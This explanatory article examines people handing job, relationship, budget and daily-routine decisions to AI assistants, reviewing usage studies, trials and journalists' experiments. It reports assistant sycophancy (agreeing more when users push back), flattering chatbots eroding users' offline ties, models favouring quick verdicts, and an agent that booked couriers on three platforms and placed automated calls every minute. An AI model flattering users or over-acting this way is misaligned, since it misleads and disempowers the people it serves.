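# Handing over major life decisions wholesale to an AI assistant

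## What it means to hand life decisions to an assistant

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers or carries out requests made in ordinary language. People ask these programs technical questions and also personal ones, such as whether to change jobs, how to answer a partner, or what to cut from the month's spending. Often they want help making up their own minds, but some would rather have the assistant decide for them, and a few want that across most of their lives.

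Maya, an invented user of this last kind, is a thirty-four-year-old hospital pharmacist. A company in another city has offered her a better-paid job, but Owen, whom she has lived with for five years, does not want to move. She ends most months overdrawn and sleeps badly because she keeps irregular hours. One evening she tells her assistant to choose her job, decide whether she stays with Owen, set her budget and schedule her day from waking to bed. She writes that she wants orders rather than options and intends to obey them.

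Real users have written things close to this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Some users sought permission for basic decisions, wrote "tell me what to do" and conceded "you know better than me", on matters from daily routine to relationships and money. These users also gave Claude titles such as "Master" or "guru", which Maya does not. Severe cases of the problems the researchers looked for appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

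A request like Maya's raises the factual question of how many people do this and how they fare afterwards. It also raises the philosophical question of whether she loses her autonomy by handing over decisions when the handover was her own idea. The companies that build assistants have to decide whether the program should accept, and assistants have already differed on this. In 2024, the journalist Kashmir Hill wrote in The New York Times about giving nearly a hundred everyday decisions to AI tools over a week. Most of the chatbots went along cheerfully, but Claude told her it was a bad idea.

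### Information, advice and delegation

For the job offer alone, Maya could ask the assistant what pharmacists earn in the other city, which is a request for information. She could ask whether to take the post, which is a request for advice that she would still weigh before deciding. She could also agree to accept or decline the post as the assistant directs, which would delegate that one decision. Maya has instead delegated wholesale, which means she has given another party the final say over several major areas of her life and intends to obey.

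If an assistant replies "take the job", the wording doesn't show whether that is advice or an order. Hobbes complained of the same confusion in *Leviathan*, his seventeenth-century treatise on government, because people say "do this" both to command and to counsel. He defined a command as an instruction given for no reason except the speaker's will, and counsel as an instruction justified by its benefit to the listener. He argued that nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it. He also made an exception that seems to fit Maya's case, which is that counsel becomes a command when the listener covenants to follow it.

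Hobbes's account of command does not fit Maya's case perfectly. She has made no covenant with anyone, only a resolution that she could drop tomorrow without wronging the assistant. Hobbes also thought that commands serve the commander, whereas Maya wants orders that serve her, which he considered the purpose of counsel. Whether she gets them depends a good deal on who controls the assistant. Hobbes's first condition for a good counsellor was that his interests should not conflict with those of the person he counsels, and Maya's assistant belongs to a company whose business interests may conflict with hers.

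For private affairs such as marrying off children or looking after an estate, he thought it best to consult several prudent advisers separately, each on his own subject, and second best to rely on one's own judgement alone. In both cases, the person whose business it was made the decision.

Whether Maya is taking advice or delegating therefore depends on what she does after she reads the answer. She is taking advice as long as she considers it and could still decide otherwise, even if she agrees every time, but once she stops considering the answers she has delegated, even if she never said so. Sharma and colleagues describe users who came back fifty to more than a hundred times in one conversation for the exact words of romantic messages, appeared to send them almost unchanged, and returned at once for the next instruction. People can drift into delegation this way without an evening like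 Maya's. Delegation is also hard to detect from outside, because a transcript seldom shows what the user thought or did next. Largely for this reason, the researchers mostly rated conversations for their *potential* to do harm.

Maya's arrangement doesn't quite fit engineers' definitions of delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it as a transfer of authority together with responsibility and accountability, under clear roles and boundaries. Maya transfers the authority and very little else, since she is the one who has to live with the new job if it turns out to be dreadful. The definitions in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identifying software agents, are closer to her position. There, *ownership* ties an agent to the human who answers for it, and *delegation* gives the agent a temporary right to act. But in both papers, a person typically sets a goal and delegates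 the task of finding the means. Maya is also handing over the question of whether five years with Owen matter more than a better job, which is hardly a question about means.

### What the assistant is, and how it comes to know her

Most current assistants run on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to write replies and then adjusted, largely using people's ratings, towards answers that users find helpful. By itself, such a model only produces text. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines an "assistant" more narrowly, as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on the user's behalf, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. In everyday use, the word covers both chatbots that reply and agents that act.

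AI agents that act for their users reached the mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as an agent that sends email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates prices, and turns a long-term goal into a plan that it then pursues. OpenAI sells a rival called "dots". Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026) announces that they are available to Plus subscribers worldwide and describes them as assistants that can take on "ongoing responsibilities".

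An assistant can only choose well for Maya if it knows something about her. Hill told her chatbots little more than that she was a journalist with a family, and felt that they were pushing her to be ordinary. Maya's assistant would have more to go on, because it has the current conversation and may have a memory of earlier ones. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes, which it typically saved when a user told it to remember something. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in 2025 and since made much more capable, that now builds a picture of the user from many chats without being asked. Users can read and correct a summary of this picture, though the summary may leave things out, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

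The assistant also relies on connected accounts, such as email, files, a calendar and a bank card. Without access to a calendar or a card, a personal agent is "little more than a glorified chatbot", according to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*. With access, it may find matters the user never raised. In Mint's *AI in your WhatsApp*, one user said his assistant had spotted a tax notice in his email, noticed that he had not dealt with it, asked for his login details and closed the matter.

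Even a lot of information like this can give a lopsided picture. If Maya writes to her assistant about Owen mainly after they have quarrelled, its record of him will be mostly about quarrels, and Owen will have had no chance to add to it. Bank statements would largely fill in what she leaves out about the budget, but no connected account would do the same for the relationship.

### Scope, duration, revocability, veto and action

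How one judges Maya's arrangement depends on its terms, and five of them matter most.

Scope is the number of areas of life that the delegation covers. Computing papers use the word more finely. In *Overlaying Governance* (2026), for example, it can mean a permitted action, a resource such as medical data, or both. If Maya had handed over only her budget, the assistant would be something like a strict bookkeeper. She has handed over four areas, and decisions in one affect the others. The post in the other city affects whether she stays with Owen, and the rent there affects her budget. An assistant that decides all four can trade one against another in a way that four separate deciders could not. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns software acting inside people's online accounts, recommends authorising one task at a time so that permission for one does not grow into a general licence,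 which is what Maya's message grants.

Delegations also differ in how long they last. Hill stopped after a week and was glad to take back control. In *I asked AI to help me make my decisions for a week*, McKay (2026) set herself the same limit for small everyday dilemmas. Software can also enforce a limit. The worked example in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* has a user, Alice, who lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses. Without an end date, Maya would have to decide to take her decisions back, and deciding is what she wanted to avoid. Even a short delegation can have long effects, though, since Maya's relationship with Owen could end in one evening.

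Revocability is how easily Maya can take the decisions back, in law and in practice. The law poses little difficulty, since she has signed nothing that binds her to obey. The products also allow withdrawal, and Meta promises that Muse users can change its access or disconnect a service whenever they like. In practice, though, revoking the assistant's authority does not undo a resignation she has already handed in. If she has not drawn up a budget for two years, she may have lost the skill or the confidence to do it. The assistant may also retain what it has learned about her; OpenAI explains that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. *Delegation Rights* argues that delegation without effective revocation starts to resemble handing over the account itself. The paper is about online accounts, but the same concern applies to a person who can no longer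 imagine running her own week.

A veto is narrower than revocation, since it rejects a particular choice but leaves the delegation in place. Hill kept one, at least in practice. When a styling app pressed her to wear a fluorescent orange exercise shirt, she could not bring herself to put it under a black blazer for the office. Maya, by asking for orders, has tried to give up her veto, but her software may restore part of it by requiring her approval for some actions. Before a dot pays for anything through ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the seller, the items and the total and then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026). Users may not review such requests carefully. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) cites Meta's executives as saying that people asked to approve every small action can start approving by reflex,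 so Muse asks only about the more sensitive ones. A bigger problem for Maya is that these checks cover only transactions and messages. An agent would ask before sending her resignation letter, but the check would not prompt her to question the verdict that she ought to resign. Reviewing every order on its merits would defeat her purpose, because she would be back to taking advice.

Finally, the assistant might only give instructions, or it might also carry them out. If it only gives instructions, Maya has to type the letter and pack the boxes herself, and she can stop at any step, whatever she has resolved. If it acts for her, she loses those chances to stop unless the software pauses for her approval. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) reports that OpenAI's desktop app gained the ability in August 2026 to read a user's text messages and send new ones, so Owen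 could in principle learn of the decision from a text that Maya did not write. Mistakes also have wider effects when an assistant acts than when it only gives advice. A man in Bengaluru who asked an assistant to arrange a courier told Mint that he ended up with bookings on three platforms, a delayed refund, and a delivery worker begging him to stop the automated calls, which were coming every minute.

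### Autonomy at its simplest

Autonomy means self-government. The ancient Greeks used the word for cities that ruled themselves, and it became common to speak of autonomous persons only much later, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*. Stoljar's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes autonomy for a person as acting on motives, reasons or values that are one's own. Governing one's life this way is personal autonomy, and people have it in degrees. It differs from doing well, since a self-governing person can choose badly, and from having many options.

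Maya's case is awkward because she gave permission. Buss and Westlund (2002) write in *个人自主权*, a Chinese translation of their encyclopedia entry on personal autonomy, that someone who claims autonomy over an area of her life denies that anyone else may exercise power there unless she has authorised it. If Owen had secretly set up the assistant to steer her, few people would hesitate to say that he had taken something from her. But Maya set it up herself, for her own reasons: she was tired, overdrawn and stuck. That evening, she seems to be governing her own life. Three months later, when she gets up at six because the assistant said six, it is less clear whose reasons she is acting on. Philosophers disagree about which of these two moments ought to count, and about whether a person could autonomously choose even to live as a slave.

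Sharma and colleagues judge disempowerment by whether a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers, or acts against her values. They do not treat deference as disempowering in itself, noting that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they cede authority. By that standard, Maya could obey the assistant for a year without being disempowered, provided its orders matched what she cares about. But someone would have to compare the orders with her values to know whether they matched, and Maya has asked to stop making that comparison.

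## How many people hand decisions to chatbots

Nobody has counted the people who, like Maya, hand major life decisions entirely to a chatbot. Researchers mostly have records of what people type, so they can estimate fairly well how often people ask a chatbot what to do, but much less well how often they let it decide.

### Asking what to do

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A language model instructed to classify the conversations picked out those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, often with a question beginning "Should I...?", and excluded requests for facts or general opinions. About 38,000 conversations, or 6%, qualified.

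Maya's questions are ordinary by this measure. Health and wellness made up 27% of the guidance conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Her combination of questions is harder to find in the figures because Anthropic filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A message about a job, a partner, a budget and a bedtime would have been counted once, probably under careers.

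Most of these people probably wanted advice. In 22% of cases they mentioned also consulting friends, family, professionals or other digital sources, though Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. Others told Claude they were using it because they could not reach or afford a professional, so they have less to compare its answer with.

### Handing decisions over

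Sharma and colleagues looked for something closer to Maya's arrangement in their study of 1.5 million conversations, sampled from a single week, 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the remaining 110,000 or so on several scales from none to severe.

The scale most directly relevant to delegation measures "action distortion potential", the potential for a person to act in ways that don't express her own values because she has left value-laden decisions or actions largely to the assistant. If a user asks about a job offer and Claude helps her work out what she wants from a job, the rating is "none". Someone who keeps the final say but asks for direction on small matters, such as whether to send a message now, is rated "mild". Someone who regularly delegates significant but isolated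 decisions is rated "moderate", and someone who outsources many decisions and actions across different areas of life is rated "severe". Maya would be rated "severe" if she followed through on her message.

A separate reliance scale measures how well a person manages without the assistant. At the severe level, the user cannot function without it. Maya could score low on this scale and high on the other, since she holds down a hospital job and is delegating by choice. Other people score high on both. One group of severely reliant users consulted Claude before virtually every action, including whether to shower or eat first.

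According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about one conversation in 6,000 showed severe action distortion potential and about one in 2,500 showed severe reliance. The first rate equals roughly 250 conversations in the sample, but it would mean nearly 17,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations, the volume Sharma and colleagues use for illustration.

The 6% and one-in-6,000 figures count different things. A single question about whether to take a job counts as a request for guidance, but a case is severe only if a person hands over many decisions, in several areas, within one conversation. At the rates in the two studies, 10,000 conversations would include about 600 requests for guidance and one or two severe cases, or about 300 cases if mild and moderate ones are included. The comparison is rough because the samples come from different months and only the guidance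 study filtered for unique users. Correcting for these differences is unlikely to close the several-hundredfold gap between requests for guidance and severe cases.

The severe rate is uncertain. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, and a few misjudged conversations can noticeably change the rate for a category this rare. In a separate check, the screening step wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations that showed moderate or severe potential for one of the study's three problems. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

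Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% in software development. (The chart in Anthropic's summary puts the relationships figure nearer 9.5%.) The 8% also includes conversations in which Claude encouraged a false belief or judged who was in the wrong, so it isn't the share of people discussing a partner who let Claude decide.

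Sharma and colleagues also found that, in about 13,000 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential, people most often handed over wording, with Claude writing complete scripts for their messages. Claude also frequently made the decision itself. Personal relationships were the most common subject, followed by careers, and money was also common. Most users came back for guidance at each new decision without handing over bigger ones as the conversation went on. One group came close to wholesale delegation. These users took Claude's instructions on medical treatment, money, parenting and legal matters, sometimes through tarot or astrology readings that Claude supplied, and reported back for the next step.

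In 0.018% of all conversations, or about one in 5,500, the researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values. Typically, users had sent a partner, an ex or a relative a message that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, then came back to express regret, with comments like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers regard the figure as a likely lower bound because it includes only people who returned to the same conversation and said so. The examples are also nearly all about messages, so they are little help in understanding people who let Claude make a decision such as which job to take and regretted it a year later.

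Users tended to like these conversations at the time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had higher approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's guidance against their own values. People who rate conversations are not typical users, but the pattern makes sense because a rating given soon after the answer reflects how it felt to be told what to do, before anyone knows how the decision turned out. The share of conversations with this potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

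Someone who intends to obey an assistant also has reason to care about sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree too readily with users. Anthropic found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users who asked about relationships disputed Claude's answers more often than others did, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not. If Maya complains about Owen and then contests the first answer, the order she receives may do little more than repeat her complaint. In a deliberately difficult test, Claude Opus 4.7, a later model, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, although Anthropic could not establish how much of the improvement came from training designed to reduce sycophancy.

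### Asking for the verdict

Delegation in everyday use often begins with the way a person words a question. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, use the name "oracle" for a large language model (LLM) that a person treats as an authority on personal questions. Oracle use means asking the model for the verdict instead of for help in reaching one. The researchers divided personal requests into four tasks, each with an oracle role for the model and an alternative that leaves the judgement to the user. In Maya's case, the eight roles might look like this:

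| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Interpreter: "Why has Owen gone quiet?" | Contextualizer: "What are some reasons he might have gone quiet?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: "Am I selfish to want to move?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see my wanting to move?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "How could I approach this offer?" |
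| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write to Owen and say I'm leaving." | Editor: "Make my message to Owen kinder." |

Oracle use is a much looser category than delegation, because the typology classifies only the question, not what the person does with the reply.

Cheng and colleagues had a language model assign roles to messages. On a sample they checked, the model agreed with two human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, which was substantial but far from perfect agreement. They first applied it to nearly 69,000 messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and ThoughtTrace. People seem readier to let a chatbot tell them what a partner's text message means than what to do about the partner. They asked for the verdict more than 90% of the time when they wanted behaviour explained or judged, but only about 45% of the time when they were choosing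 what to do.

Public collections are of little use for tracking how one person's habits change, so the researchers also recruited 52 Americans who uploaded their own ChatGPT or Claude histories, a total of 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. To protect privacy, the donors passed on only the labels. Over those years, the share of oracle requests as a whole rose (correlation with time 0.80), as did requests for a decision (0.72), while requests for the strategist's help in finding an approach fell. Correlations of that size indicate a fairly steady rise, but don't measure how steep it was.

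Between September 2024 and August 2026, the odds that a message about work or learning asked for a decision grew by about 35% a year. The odds for messages about relationships did not change significantly. This suggests that people like the donors are increasingly likely to ask a chatbot whether to accept a job offer, with no clear change in how likely they are to ask whether to stay with a partner.

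The donors were also an unusual group. Of 932 people who began the screening survey, 139 used AI regularly enough for personal matters to qualify, and 52 of those finished. The models also changed over the same period, and better answers may have led people to ask blunter questions. The study is good evidence that some habitual users ask AI for decisions more than they used to, but it is a weak basis for conclusions about the public.

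### What people say about their own use

Before the donors saw any results, Cheng and colleagues asked them how they used AI. The donors' combined answers ranked the decision-maker role fourth, but it came first in their logs. The deliberator role, in which the AI lays out considerations and leaves the judgement to the user, came second in their answers and second from last in the logs. Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the most frequent role in their own logs. One donor wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" after seeing the analysis.

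The survey's wording may explain part of this gap. It described oracle use as "Decide what I should do", which sounds starker than most of what people type. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan her evening may think she is collecting ideas, while a classifier that goes by the words will count her message as a request for a decision. Even so, nearly all the donors accepted the analysis as accurate, and two thirds expressed surprise.

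When asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, only 6 donors leaned towards being told what to do, which is what Maya wants. Another 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion, and 24 preferred an equal balance between direction and support for their own judgement. The donors had just looked at charts of their own dependence, which may have nudged them towards the more independent answer. When asked to name one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI in this way. One donor described asking for decisions mainly under stress and going back to working things out alone when life calmed down, so oracle use may come and go.

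Vendors' surveys of their customers deserve little weight compared with the logs, and so do executives' stories about users who consult a chatbot on everything. The surveys are open to the same self-reporting errors, and the stories usually come without any method that others could check.

Self-reports are more useful for finding out what delegation is like. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), Milton, Ajmani and colleagues collected written testimonials in summer 2025 from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least weekly. About a quarter of them (74) agreed that they felt dependent on it. This is not an estimate for young adults in general, because the researchers recruited through an internal newsletter for interns and a website that pays people to take part in studies.

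Many of the 290 participants said that being dependent on a chatbot includes handing decisions over to it. One person who felt dependent used a chatbot for "work, health, and life decisions", and another felt unable to decide anything without consulting it first. Others wrote about people they knew. One described an acquaintance who had asked a chatbot for the children's daily routine, including when they should get up and go to bed. Maya asked for such a routine only for herself. The study does not count how many participants delegated decisions, and its second-hand accounts may be unfair to the people they describe.

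On existing questionnaires, the dependent group mostly disagreed with statements that would suggest addiction, such as that they could not bear to lose access. They typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the others used one several times a week, but session length did not differ significantly between the groups. The dependent group also said they used a chatbot more because it validated their thoughts and feelings.

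### Why people ask for verdicts

Cheng and colleagues tested people's beliefs about AI and the model's behavior as possible causes of oracle use. In the first study, 520 people discussed a decision that was troubling them. About half knew they were talking to an AI. The rest believed they were talking to another participant, but were actually talking to one of the same models playing a human. Those who knew it was an AI asked for verdicts in 20% of their messages, compared with 11% in the other group.

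This is limited evidence that people treat machines as authorities, because the two groups did not differ significantly in the first message, before the partner had replied (30% against 26%). The gap may come more from how the partner answered than from what people expected, since a model playing an ordinary person writes differently from one acting as an assistant. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, people who had described AI in warmer terms beforehand were more likely to ask for a verdict, but this is only an association, because nobody assigned them their views.

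The second study drew on an earlier experiment in which 1,015 people talked regularly for three weeks to a chatbot that was randomly assigned to flatter them, challenge them, or do neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot and 5.5% to the challenging one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. The differences are small, but random assignment makes them better evidence of a cause than the first study provides. A chatbot that disagrees with its users seems to prompt requests for verdicts about as often as one that agrees, perhaps because both keep taking sides.

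Assistants may also be quick to supply verdicts. When the researchers had three commercial models choose between possible goals for the user, the models chose "a fast answer" about half the time. They gave fewer verdicts when told that the user wanted to work the matter out. In a comparison using smaller models, 200 paid raters preferred the original replies, which gave verdicts, to replies from versions trained to hold back. But they said the replies that held back would better help them develop their own interpretation. Like the approval ratings for Claude, this suggests that a company that trains its assistant on immediate preferences may end up encouraging people to hand over more decisions.

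### What a single transcript cannot show

The rate of one in 6,000 conversations could be well below the share of people who delegate widely. If Maya had asked about the job on Monday, about Owen on Tuesday and about her budget on Wednesday, each in a new conversation, Anthropic's researchers would have seen at most a few ordinary requests for advice, even if she followed every answer. The dependent young adults in Milton and colleagues' study, who were frequent users, could be just as hard to spot.

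The estimate could also be too high. One heavy user can account for several severe conversations in a week, and some of the people who called Claude "Master" were role-playing.

Donated chat histories solve part of the problem because they follow the same person for years, but they only record the conversations. They cannot show whether a user resigned from a job, would have resigned anyway, or was glad to have done it. Researchers have to ask users afterward, as the UK AI Security Institute did in a trial. Anthropic cites that trial as finding that people are very likely to adopt an AI's guidance, even when the stakes are high.

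## What happens to people who follow a chatbot's advice

In the trial Anthropic cites, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 UK adults talk to a chatbot in July 2025 and questioned them again two to three weeks later. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports that three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. At the follow-up, they felt no better than people who had talked to it about their hobbies.

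### One conversation and a follow-up

Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered sixteen questions that helped them settle on a problem, and discussed it for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, then one of the most popular models. The researchers varied three things in the chatbot's instructions: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific steps or general advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. This 2×2×2 design produced eight versions, which the researchers assigned to participants at random. A ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest.

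At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups said they had done what the chatbot advised. So did 59.5% of the hobbies group, a high share for people who had not come with a problem. GPT-4o tended to make suggestions whatever the subject, and suggestions about hobbies are usually easy to try. Some people may also have said yes to please the researchers. The gap of 16 percentage points is therefore a better guide than the 75.6% to how much discussing a personal problem increases the share of people who report following the advice.

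Neither figure measures how often the chatbot changed what someone did. If Maya already planned to ask Owen why he won't move, and the assistant told her to ask him, she would count as having followed its advice. Existing plans probably don't explain all of the compliance, though, because people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them.

Of the three instructions, only the personal details made a reliable difference, raising the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but the chatbot had only what people had entered in a few questionnaires. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger for assistants that can draw on dozens or hundreds of past conversations, as Maya's might.

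People did not seem to become more cautious as the stakes rose. A language model rated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the main advice in each conversation was. People reported following more than 60% of the advice with high or very high stakes, which did not differ reliably from the rate for trivial advice. On the scale for consequences, a career move counts as high and a divorce as very high, so Maya's questions would be near the top. The trial has little evidence about decisions like hers, since most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems.

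The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the hobbies group. This is the "temporary reduction" in the paper's summary, measured against people who had just spent 20 minutes on something they enjoy. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who had not, but the same was true of people who had followed advice about a hobby. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better.

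The finding of no lasting benefit is weaker than it sounds because every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show how these people would have fared with a friend's advice or with none. Average wellbeing after three weeks is also a poor measure of a big decision. If Maya moved, she might well be miserable three weeks later but glad she had moved after two years.

Her arrangement differs from the trial in other ways. Participants had one conversation, with a model that more capable ones have since replaced, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution. Nobody checked whether they had done what they reported. Most importantly, they had not promised to obey the model and were free to weigh each suggestion. The trial shows that people readily act on a chatbot's advice, which makes it plausible that someone like Maya would carry out her resolution, but it doesn't measure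 what would happen if she did.

### Repeated conversations

In *Tailored to you*, a 2026 Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship topics, such as setting boundaries, with a chatbot every day for five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier sessions, another's received a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant, and a third's received neither. In all three groups, people became slightly more willing to take the chatbot's advice from one day to the next. They also felt closer to it and rated it as more competent and useful.

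At first, personalisation had the opposite effect from the one in the UK trial. After the first day, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than the third group, though the gap later narrowed. The two results may not conflict, since Luettgau and colleagues asked people weeks later what they had done, while Akbulut and colleagues asked about their response that day. The initial reluctance can't be entirely a reaction to a chatbot having too much information about them, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the extra instructions they gave the personalised models caused it.

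By the end, the three groups did not differ in self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do what they set out to do. But all three groups had AI, so the comparison would not have shown a loss common to all of them.

The study did find that people in the memory group and the unpersonalised group ended the week less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends or experts for advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, over three weeks, people who talked to a flattering chatbot became nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family, and reported less satisfaction with their offline social lives. This would matter for Maya, because her friends have met Owen and could tell her if the assistant had misjudged him.

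### Whether people check the answers

Experiments at the Wharton School suggest that many people barely scrutinize the advice they take from AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task while still reasoning about the whole.

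Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to AI could consult a version of ChatGPT that gave the right answer to some puzzles and confidently explained the tempting wrong answer to others.

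In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how much they relied on it, because its mistakes were ones people tend to make on their own. Accuracy is better evidence of the chatbot's influence. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and only 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Having access to it also raised people's confidence in their answers by 11.7 percentage points, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

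People checked more when they had a reason to. In the third experiment, participants who earned a bonus for each correct answer and learned straight away whether they were right rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group with neither bonus nor feedback. Maya has plenty at stake, which gives her an incentive similar to the bonus, but she won't get the same feedback, because if she leaves Owen she will never find out how staying would have gone.

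Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the research as showing that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles per person are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The puzzles have correct answers and matter little to the people solving them, whereas a question about a partner depends largely on what the person wants. People may be more critical when values are involved. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it came with bad reasons. Shaw and Nave themselves accept that deferring can be sensible when the system is better at the task.

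The puzzle experiments are less relevant to Maya, who has said she won't check, than to people who believe they are only taking advice. Someone who reads the assistant's recommendation, finds it convincing and feels more certain may sincerely say they weighed it.

### Confidence and skill afterwards

Maya may one day want to make her own decisions again, and she will need to be able to. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 1,222 people, on how people perform after AI help is taken away. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74%. The people who had used AI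 were also more likely to skip a problem.

This first result is probably exaggerated, because AI help made it easier for people who could not do fractions to avoid being excluded. A second experiment fixed this and found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%, and no significant difference in skipping. In that experiment, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers, as Maya does, did worst afterwards, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as those without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may come from the kind of person who asks for answers.

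The loss appeared after 10 to 15 minutes of help, and the researchers tested for it immediately, so nobody knows whether it would have lasted until the next morning. Doing fractions is also very different from deciding how to live. Maya's budgeting skills might fade in a similar way, but knowing whether a person wants to stay with someone is harder to think of as a skill.

Confidence may change separately from skill. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after they stopped using the AI. If this carries over to personal decisions, following an assistant that sounds very confident for a while could make Maya more confident without making her better at choosing. Turning advice down can also raise confidence. *Metacognition and Confidence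 Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports experiments in which people who asked for an AI's advice and then did not rely on it gained more confidence than others. Maya would not get this increase, because she has resolved to do what the assistant says.

The evidence on long-term effects is mostly impressions. Some young adults in the study by Milton and colleagues thought that dependence on a chatbot had stalled their acquaintances' personal development, or sent it into a "catastrophic nosedive", but they were judging from the outside. Cheng and colleagues raise the possibility that people who defer to AI come to feel less ownership of their judgements and actions, but say the effect remains unclear.

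### Journalists who took orders

A few journalists have tried a short version of what Maya proposes. In Esquire Singapore's *From Hinge Dates to Haircuts, I Let ChatGPT Dictate My Life* (2026), the writer promised to follow ChatGPT's advice for a month. It recommended a haircut, an exercise plan, a technique for first-date conversation and the kinds of friends to make.

The writer followed ChatGPT's advice selectively. His hairdresser picked the cut from several suggestions, and he asked for a lazier version of the exercise plan. When ChatGPT recommended dating a craftsperson, such as a furniture maker, a "barista-philosopher" or an ethical tattoo artist, he ruled out the last two and found someone in the construction industry. At the end he was glad to regain his "free will". His mood improved over the next couple of weeks. He attributed this to asking people questions again, but he had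 also just returned from Morocco and was planning a second date.

McKay spent a week asking ChatGPT what to do. She carried a pineapple around the city at its suggestion, but went tree planting in the rain despite its warning that it would be miserable. On the last day, after a week of small requests, ChatGPT itself offered to take over properly if she typed "Run my day". She found it too eager, but did not rule out the offer.

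Hill also refused an order when she disliked it enough, so none of the three fully gave up the power to refuse. They also knew when the experiment would end and that they would write about it, which made funny advice more useful to them. Almost every decision they handed over was reversible, and nobody resigned or left a partner. Each experiment had one participant and no comparison, so their relief at stopping could have come from the chatbot itself, the novelty wearing off or the need to give the article an ending. Their accounts are most useful for showing how quickly people start making exceptions.

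### How good the advice is

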